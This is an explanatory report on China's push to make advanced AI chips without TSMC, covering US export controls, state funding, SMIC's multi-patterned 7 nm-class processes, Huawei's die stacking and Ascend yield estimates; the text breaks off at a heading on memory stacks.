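# China's effort to make advanced AI chips without TSMC

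## Why is China building its own advanced chips, and who pays for it?

Since 2020 Chinese companies have been trying to make advanced AI chips at home. US export rules bar them from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and from buying the best products of Nvidia, the American market leader. The effort depends mainly on Huawei, the electronics company that designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, which manufactures them. Central and local governments provide much of the money.

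### How companies make an AI chip

A designer, such as Huawei or Nvidia, draws the circuit and sells the finished product. A foundry, such as TSMC or SMIC, manufactures chips that other companies design. It prints the circuit many times on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 12 inches across, and cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. Some dies fail, and the share that work is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so a low yield makes each working chip more expensive. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packager joins the processor and memory into one device.

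Foundries group their manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" that no longer measure anything on the chip. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, and so more computing for the same silicon and electricity. Below, "7 nm-class" means any process whose transistor density is close to that of TSMC's 7 nm generation, which entered mass production in 2018.

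Making advanced chips depends on lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only they can print the finest patterns in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A foundry can reach 7 nm-class density with them by forming the pattern of a single layer in several coarser steps.

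### What Huawei lost

Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, and in early 2020 it was, with Apple, among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm chips.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant exporters needed a licence to send it US goods or technology. TSMC could still supply Huawei because it made its chips in Taiwan, with too little American content for the listing to apply. In May 2020 the department began requiring any foundry in the world to get a licence if it used American equipment or software to make chips Huawei had designed. Every advanced foundry used such equipment or software. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments in September. Huawei could still design advanced chips but had no foundry to make its best ones. It launched the Mate 40 phones in October 2020 and the Mate X2 in February 2021 with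 5 nm processors that TSMC had already delivered. As that stock ran down, Huawei released new flagship phones without 5G. 5G returned in 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, which used a chip made by SMIC.

### The controls since then

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, then restricted the other routes to advanced chips, one of which the Dutch government had already closed.

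- 2019: under US pressure, the Dutch government let lapse the licence that ASML needed to ship SMIC an EUV machine. SMIC has never received one.
- December 2020: BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. It would presumptively refuse licences for equipment that only 10 nm and finer processes need. For other equipment it kept deciding case by case, and most DUV machines have uses at older nodes too.
- October 2022: BIS blocked sales to China of AI chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of links between chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also blocked US tools for Chinese factories that make processors at 16 nm or finer. Its aim, BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance.
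- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed, because Nvidia had been selling China versions with slower links, and set limits on total performance and on performance per unit of chip area.
- December 2024: with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) the controls reached HBM. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the new control category. It matters because Korean and American companies make nearly all HBM.
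- January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put the burden of checking on foundries and packagers. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. TSMC-made dies had turned up in Huawei's products a few months earlier.

US policy on finished Nvidia chips has gone back and forth. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. Washington began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then, Beijing was telling companies not to buy it. For the stronger H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter has to show that US customers will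 not wait longer for their chips, send samples of each shipment to an independent American laboratory, and ship no more than half as much to China as to US users. Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping, after $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

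The latest rule covers chips that never enter China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies. Press reports disagree about the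 rule's date because BIS (2026) dated its press release 15 November, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th, the day it took effect.

A less noticed part of the same rule removes some of the ways a foundry or packager could clear a chip for a designer in a restricted country. As a result, even Chinese companies that aren't on a blacklist will find it harder to have large processors made abroad.

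China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day, as Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* for the state-run Global Times. Leading Chinese AI developers seem to be planning to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to the brokerage Orient Securities, which Yicai Global cites in *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. A brokerage is not a neutral source during a share rally, but the incentive is clear, because a developer that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips has to use another company's.

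### The machines that China can still buy

The biggest gap in the export controls concerns DUV machines. ASML still sells immersion DUV machines in China, as The Next Web notes, and some of them can do 7 nm-class work. The Dutch government has required licences for the newer immersion models since 2023 and for two older ones since 2024, but factories that declare an older node have continued to get machines, even though the declaration doesn't change what the machines can print.

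The gap also extends to servicing, since lithography machines need constant repair, spare parts and software updates. Sen. Ricketts's office (2026) complains that allied companies provide tools and servicing that American companies may not, and that Chinese firms evade the restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension.

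Ricketts is one of the sponsors of the MATCH Act, a bill that would close both gaps. The original version would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. It would also ban equipment sales, servicing and technical support for any factory of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Tom's Hardware in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, allied governments would get 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies. An amendment has since removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool.

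The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026. Its supporters in Congress want to attach it to the annual defence act, but negotiators were still working on the text in late November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). The Dutch prime minister has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026); China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year. ASML argues that a cut-off would push China to develop its own machines sooner. The company has an interest in saying so, but the history of Huawei and SMIC since 2020 gives the argument some weight.

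### The Big Fund

The state's main instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It consists of three separate companies, one for each phase. State bodies provide the capital, and professional managers choose the investments. The fund buys shares in chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers.

| Phase | Founded | Capital | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
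| One | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank's investment arm, the state tobacco monopoly |
| Two | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | The same, with many provincial and city investment companies |
| Three | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank's investment arm, six large state-owned banks |

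These sums are commitments. The banks in phase three, for example, expected to pay in their share over as long as ten years.

A subsidy is money that a company receives and keeps. The Big Fund gets shares in return for its money, and it sold parts of many phase-one holdings after their share prices had risen. Its investment resembles a subsidy when it accepts a lower return than any private investor would. The OECD calls this below-market equity, and in a 2019 comparison of 21 large chip companies it found such support concentrated in China.

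SMIC's most advanced factory, for example, belongs to a joint venture in Shanghai called SMIC South. When the venture raised capital in May 2020, the same month that Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, phase two of the Big Fund put in $1.5 billion and a Shanghai city fund put in $750 million. The deal left SMIC with 38.5% of the venture, the two phases of the Big Fund with a combined 37.6%, and Shanghai's funds with the rest. The state's investment funds therefore owned more of the country's leading production line than SMIC, which ran it. The Big Fund also holds shares in SMIC itself, in YMTC and in CXMT. Phase two's stake in CXMT is 8.7%, according to CXMT's December 2025 prospectus.

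Phase three has invested mostly through other funds. Around the start of 2025 it committed almost two thirds of its capital to three of them: 93 billion and 71 billion yuan to two investment partnerships, and 60 billion to a new national fund for AI companies. The partnerships publish little, and their purchases become public mainly when a listed company has to disclose one. In September 2025 the toolmaker Piotech announced that one of the partnerships would invest up to 450 million yuan in its bonding equipment subsidiary. Bonding equipment joins wafers or dies face to face, and makers of stacked memory need it.

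Local governments also contribute a lot of money, but nobody has a reliable total. Investment companies of Hefei and its province, Anhui, own more of CXMT than the Big Fund does. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for Huawei's competitors, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the central government and its home city, Shenzhen, to build chip factories. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was considering a further package of 200 to 500 billion yuan.

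### What SMIC earns

SMIC could not have paid for this expansion out of its own earnings. In 2025 it spent $8.1 billion on plant and equipment, against revenue of $9.3 billion, according to figures Eastland (2026) collected in *是时候重估中芯国际了* for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

SMIC's revenue still reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网财经. Depreciation, the gradual writing-off of equipment, made up about 42% of the cost of sales. More depreciation will follow, because SMIC had $13.2 billion of unfinished plant on its books at the end of 2025 and writes off its machines over four to five years. About a third of the quarter's profit, $223 million out of $651 million, belonged to outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries,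 among whom state funds are prominent.

SMIC trails TSMC most in revenue per wafer. Eastland calculates that in the first half of 2026 SMIC took in about $2,174 per 12-inch wafer and TSMC about $8,940. Most of the difference arises because TSMC sells large volumes at nodes that SMIC does not offer, while SMIC mainly makes older chips for appliances, phones and cars. These figures therefore do not compare prices for the same work.

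SMIC's record quarter is little guide to how its AI processors are doing. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the company's co-chief executive credited faster demand for AI-related products, but the ones he named were power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. These are mostly mature products. SMIC does not report AI revenue separately, so outsiders cannot tell from its accounts whether it makes or loses money on Huawei's Ascend chips.

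### Capability or waste?

Critics of the spending can point to failed companies and corruption cases. HSMC, a Wuhan start-up backed by the district government, promised in 2017 to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips, with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. It ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed conglomerate that had entered the industry by buying companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds the same year. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of its management company. In 2025 Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, received a suspended death sentence for corruption.

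The economists Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, in *Picking Winners?* (2022), studied subsidies to listed Chinese companies between 2007 and 2018. They found little evidence that the subsidies went to more productive companies or made recipients more productive afterwards. Their data cover direct subsidies in all industries, so the findings are only loosely relevant to a fund that buys shares in chip companies.

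Some state-funded factories do work. CXMT was founded in 2016 and, according to Eastland, now processes about 300,000 12-inch wafers a month, tying it with SMIC as the largest producer in mainland China. SMIC South makes 7 nm-class chips. After 2020, private investors would have had little reason to finance that line, because it could not get EUV machines and its supplies depended on US licenses. This is probably the best argument that state money bought something China would otherwise lack.

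Even Chinese commentators disagree about how much state funding has achieved. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst whom Ma quotes, considers the gap with the international frontier "no longer wide". Eastland writes that SMIC has almost none of the market for advanced processes, and that a breakthrough depends on Chinese-made EUV machines, which SMIC cannot build. SMIC's revenue per wafer fits Eastland's account better. State capital has paid for large volumes of memory and older chips, and for one advanced production line that runs without the EUV machines its competitors use.

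## How does SMIC make 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines?

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Within days, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened the phone's Kirin 9000S processor and concluded that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm-class process called N+2. The October 2022 controls were meant to hold Chinese factories to much less advanced processes. Three weeks after the phone went on sale, Raimondo told Congress that she was upset, but that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale".

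Engineers already knew that 7 nm chips could be made without EUV machines, because TSMC's original 7 nm process used none. In 2022 TechInsights had also found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC made it on N+1, the predecessor of N+2 (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, SemiAnalysis). A mining chip is much easier to make than a phone processor because it repeats one small circuit many times, needs little memory and can still work when some of the copies fail.

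### Why one exposure is not enough

Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and this limits how close together a lithography machine can print lines. The usual formula is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the water in an immersion DUV machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light and the quality of the light-sensitive coating. In a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25, and the practical minimum in a factory is about 0.28.

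With 193 nm light, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the lines have a pitch of about 80 nm. An EUV machine with 13.5 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.33 can print a pitch of about 33 nm, even with a much easier k1 of 0.4.

The finest wires in TSMC's original 7 nm process are about 40 nm apart. A DUV machine can't print them directly, but a foundry can print a pattern with 80 nm spacing, then double it to get 40 nm or quadruple it to get 20 nm. In N+3, SMIC's newest process, the finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. Doubling can't put wires that close together, so SMIC has to quadruple a coarser pattern.

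### Quadruple patterning, step by step

SMIC uses the same method for the fins of its transistors, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Ahmad and Wagner infer from cross-sections that it prints lines 128 nm apart and ends up with fins 32 nm apart. The technique, self-aligned quadruple patterning, goes roughly like this:

1. A DUV machine prints parallel lines 128 nm apart, and an etching tool copies them into a sacrificial layer underneath.
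2. A deposition tool coats these lines with a thin, even film, on the top and on both sides.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down. It removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing against the sides of the lines, as "spacers".
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Each leaves two spacers behind, so the pattern now repeats every 64 nm. Double patterning stops here.
5. The foundry copies the spacers into a second sacrificial layer and repeats steps 2 to 4, which brings the spacing down to 32 nm.
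6. A final etch transfers the lines into the silicon. For wires, it makes trenches that the foundry fills with copper.
7. All this produces an unbroken grid, and a circuit needs lines that start and stop. Further exposures, each with its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern), cut the lines where the design calls for an end.

The spacers are "self-aligned" because they form against existing lines, so no second exposure has to line up with the gaps. Their positions depend on the film's thickness and the width of the first lines, and small errors in either make the final lines or gaps uneven. In SMIC's finest layer, Ahmad and Wagner measured wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide.

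Nothing similar helps position the cuts. The gaps between those wires are only about 10 nm, so a cut that lands more than about 5 nm off target starts to damage the neighbouring wire.

Each added step also keeps the wafer in the factory longer, and SMIC needs more machines and masks for the same output. Each step can introduce defects too. If a hundred extra steps each spoiled one die in a thousand, about a tenth of the dies would be lost. Intel had serious trouble with this when it used quadruple patterning for its 10 nm generation, and it shipped those chips in volume about three years late.

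### What N+3 achieves

Huawei introduced the first N+3 chip, the Kirin 9030, in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. SemiAnalysis cut open a Kirin 9030 and compared it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers. Ahmad and Wagner published the measurements in June 2026. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they give.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
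|---|---|---|---|
| Finest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Designers build a chip from standard cells, small groups of transistors laid out in rows. A cell's area depends on its height and on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates. Both fell by 9.5% from N+2 to N+3, so the same cell takes up about 18% less area (0.905 × 0.905 ≈ 0.819).

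SMIC achieved part of its transistor density through layout. In its N+3 process, the electrical contact sits directly on top of the working part of the transistor, whereas TSMC's N6 puts it to one side. SMIC's placement makes the cell shorter but harder to manufacture.

The 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm that Intel ships on 18A, its most advanced process, but by Ahmad and Wagner's measure, N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A. The pitch is for short wires inside a cell, and the layers above them also limit how many transistors a designer can connect. Intel doesn't need such tight wires because it has moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room at the front.

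The gap is wider in power efficiency. The Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, and Apple's fastest core is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's older style of core design rather than SMIC's process. A comparison with Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, roughly separates the two causes. At about the same power, the M1 is 57% faster than the Kirin. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and its clock speed is about 16% higher, which depends more on the process. This split understates the role of the process, because a denser process also gives designers more transistors to use.

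TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls SMIC's N+3 process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had in mass production by 2020.

Other Chinese factories may soon use the same methods. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction.

### More of the same: N+4 and N+5

SMIC has published no roadmap beyond N+3, so the figures for its next processes are projections. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could reach a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm. That would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly 20% more than N+3 and about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. The research group Epoch AI also expects a 20% gain, apparently based on the same projection.

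N+4 would be hard to make because two more wiring layers would probably be too fine for double patterning. These layers, the two above the finest one, now have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which SMIC can still produce with double patterning. N+4 would probably need 36 and 35 nm. Double patterning could reach 36 nm only at the theoretical minimum k1 of 0.25, and it could not reach 35 nm at all, so both layers would probably need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could use a wider pitch for one of them, but that would make the wiring less flexible.

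For N+5, Ahmad and Wagner imagine SMIC moving the power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has begun to do, and reaching about 164 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align features on both sides, and its chips would still cost more than rivals' chips of the same density. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

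### Chinese lithography machines

China made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines that it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching and deposition between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint. Those gains help SMIC because multi-patterning requires more etching and deposition steps.

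The first Chinese immersion DUV machines have reached factories. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered five, which are undergoing validation for 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compares this output of five a year with ASML's 130.

The most advanced Chinese DUV machine, made by Yuliangsheng, is comparable to one that ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Making chips below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years. Multi-patterning requires especially accurate alignment because every cut has to line up with a pattern from an earlier exposure.

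China is also trying to build EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to TechSpot. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips. Reuters reported that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

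It had still made none by August 2026, according to James. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source, which it says has 90% Chinese components and will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. The light source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The sources in ASML's current machines produce around 500 watts. A weaker source needs longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour.

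*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results.

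ASML took 18 years to get from a first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team may be quicker, since it knows the technology works and has people who have built it before. But a factory needs machines that run day and night with few faults, and no public evidence suggests China is close to building them. Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to matter for AI chips before 2030.

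### LogicFolding

Huawei's own plan is to improve chips without finer printing or smaller transistors. In May 2026 it presented LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. In an ordinary chip, a signal may have to travel a long way sideways, and small amplifiers along the wire keep it strong. If the designer puts the two ends of that path on different dies, one above the other, the signal travels only a short vertical distance. It arrives sooner and uses less energy, and the chip needs fewer amplifiers.

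Huawei joins the dies with hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads directly together without solder. China is fairly well placed to use this technique. According to Epoch AI, the memory maker YMTC already uses it in its flash memory, and export controls don't cover most of the tools.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip Huawei launched in September 2026. Huawei says stacking raised the chip's density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre and lets its fastest cores reach 3.1 GHz (TechNode, 2026). The Kirin 9030's fastest core runs at 2.75 GHz.

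These densities are not comparable with SemiAnalysis's, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one, while SemiAnalysis works from the size of two typical circuits in a single layer. The results differ even for the unstacked Kirin 9030, which comes out at 155 million by Huawei's count and 113 million by SemiAnalysis's. Comparing Huawei's 238 million with another foundry's figure therefore can't show that SMIC has caught up. Ahmad and Wagner compared stacked chips on the same basis and got about 460 million for AMD's MI450X, an AI chip from 2026, and 295 million for Huawei's plan for 2031.

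Stacking also uses more silicon per chip. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the chip analysts Kurnal Insights measured two dies of 120.65 mm² each in the Kirin 9050 Pro. Together they take about 241 mm² of wafer, against roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. By Huawei's count, the new chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than its predecessor. Huawei's supply of advanced wafers is limited, so using more silicon per chip means it can make fewer chips.

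It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open the Kirin 9050 Pro, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes the results. The upper die does the computing and seems to be made with N+3. The lower die, apparently made with N+2, holds cache (fast memory for data in current use) and input and output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) also questions how much logic is stacked if the lower die is mostly cache.

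AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die for years. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro has much denser connections between its dies, and each major block spans both dies, with caches directly beneath the circuits that use them. The chip is good evidence that Huawei's suppliers can do fine-pitch hybrid bonding in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that they can stack two layers of busy logic, which an AI chip would need.

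This is harder mainly because of heat. Two working layers produce their heat in the area of one, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) summarises the measurements that He Tingbo, Huawei's head of semiconductors, gave in response to this concern. At equal performance, power fell by 41% in the fast processor cores, 58% in the graphics unit and 66% in the AI unit.

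Most of the saving in the last figure comes from running a larger AI unit slowly. Huawei cut the unit's clock speed by 63% and its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save about 58%. To do the same work at a slower clock, the unit must do more of it in parallel, and stacking makes room for that. Huawei has less freedom to do this in an AI chip, where it wants as much computing as possible from each die. According to He's paper, power could rise if designers use the time saved to increase the clock speed.

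The bonding is also difficult. The Kirin 9050 Pro has around 50 million connections, with copper pads 1.5 micrometres apart, and Huawei wants to reduce that spacing to 0.72 micrometres within three years. If the wafers are even slightly warped or misaligned, some pads don't connect. Design software also has to handle circuits on two levels, and TrendForce reports that these problems will take another three to five years to solve. Huawei has put the chip only in expensive models, and an analyst cited by IT之家 suspects that many of the stacks still fail during packaging.

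These problems get worse as chips get larger. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where half of two-die phone stacks work, only about 1% would work if each die measured 800 mm². Huawei therefore plans to gain experience with several more generations of phone chips before the first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, which is due in 2030. Until then, it will have to get most of its gains from larger dies or more dies per package.

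## How many AI chips can Huawei make, and what limits the number?

Huawei probably made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and may make about 1.5 million in 2026. These are outside estimates, and the lowest for 2025 is a quarter of the highest.

An AI chip needs several parts, and the scarcest one sets the total. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies, which do the computing, and eight stacks of HBM. So:

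number of 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

With 2 million working dies and 4 million memory stacks, for example, Huawei has enough stacks for only 500,000 packages. If a fifth of those packages fail, it gets 400,000 chips and has a million dies left over.

### How die size affects yield

Because defects land on a wafer more or less at random, the share of dies without any is roughly:

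yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the dies work for one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At the same density, Huawei's AI chips would come out like this:

| | 910C | 950 series |
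|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a 12-inch wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

The 950's dies are 40% smaller than the 910C's, but a wafer produces more than three times as many chips. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did.

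Real yields can be higher than the formula suggests. An AI processor repeats the same core many times, so the designer can switch off the faulty cores and still sell the die. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such units and ships with 132 active.

### Published yield estimates

Reuters, the Financial Times and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* got their figures for Ascend yields from unnamed people close to the companies. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarises CSIS's numbers. Epoch AI's yield figure is an assumption in a model.

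| Source | Date | Product | What the figure covers | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | November 2024 | 910B from SMIC | Unclear | about 50% |
| Reuters | November 2024 | 910C from SMIC | Unclear | about 20% |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | Latest Ascend chips | Unclear | close to 40% |
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm chips | Fully working dies | about 20% |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 910C | Packages | about 75% |
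| Epoch AI | 2026 | 910B and 910C | Packages | 80% |

The yield figures disagree partly because they measure different things. A 910C contains two 910B dies, so Reuters' 50% and 20% are unlikely both to be die yields for the same process. They are easier to reconcile if the 20% is the yield of finished two-die packages. The CSIS figure of 20% counts only fully working dies, while someone at Huawei might also count dies it can sell with some cores switched off.

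Yields also change as a factory gains experience. For a 665 mm² die, a yield of 20% corresponds to 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 40% corresponds to 0.14. SMIC could therefore double its yield by removing a little over 40% of its defects, although the extra steps of multi-patterning make defects harder to reduce.

### Two million dies from TSMC

In 2024 and 2025 Huawei also had dies from TSMC, so it did not have to rely on SMIC's yields. In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had found one in an Ascend 910B. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI describes as a shell company for Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

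US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, puts the number above 2.9 million, using SemiAnalysis's own data. Epoch AI says Huawei paid roughly $500 million for them. At about $10,000 a wafer, a common estimate for TSMC's 7 nm process, that would buy 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies before defects. A yield of 50% would leave 2 million working dies and 73% would leave 2.9 million, so the price is compatible with both estimates.

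A year later, TechInsights examined the 910C and found TSMC dies in several samples, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older type, according to GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'*. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

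A few samples can't show how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies, but the share could be large. Patel and colleagues count about 2 million dies in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 shipments. Allowing for packages that failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million. The dies from TSMC could have covered all of that, although Patel and colleagues say Huawei also used some from SMIC. Ascend sales in those two years are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

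TSMC stopped supplying the intermediaries and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In November 2024 the US government told TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and the stricter rules for foundries followed in January. Reports that TSMC paid a $1 billion fine are unconfirmed.

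Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting server processors, and probably networking chips, from TSMC through shell companies. If so, SMIC had more wafers left for Ascend chips.

### Thirteen million stacks of memory

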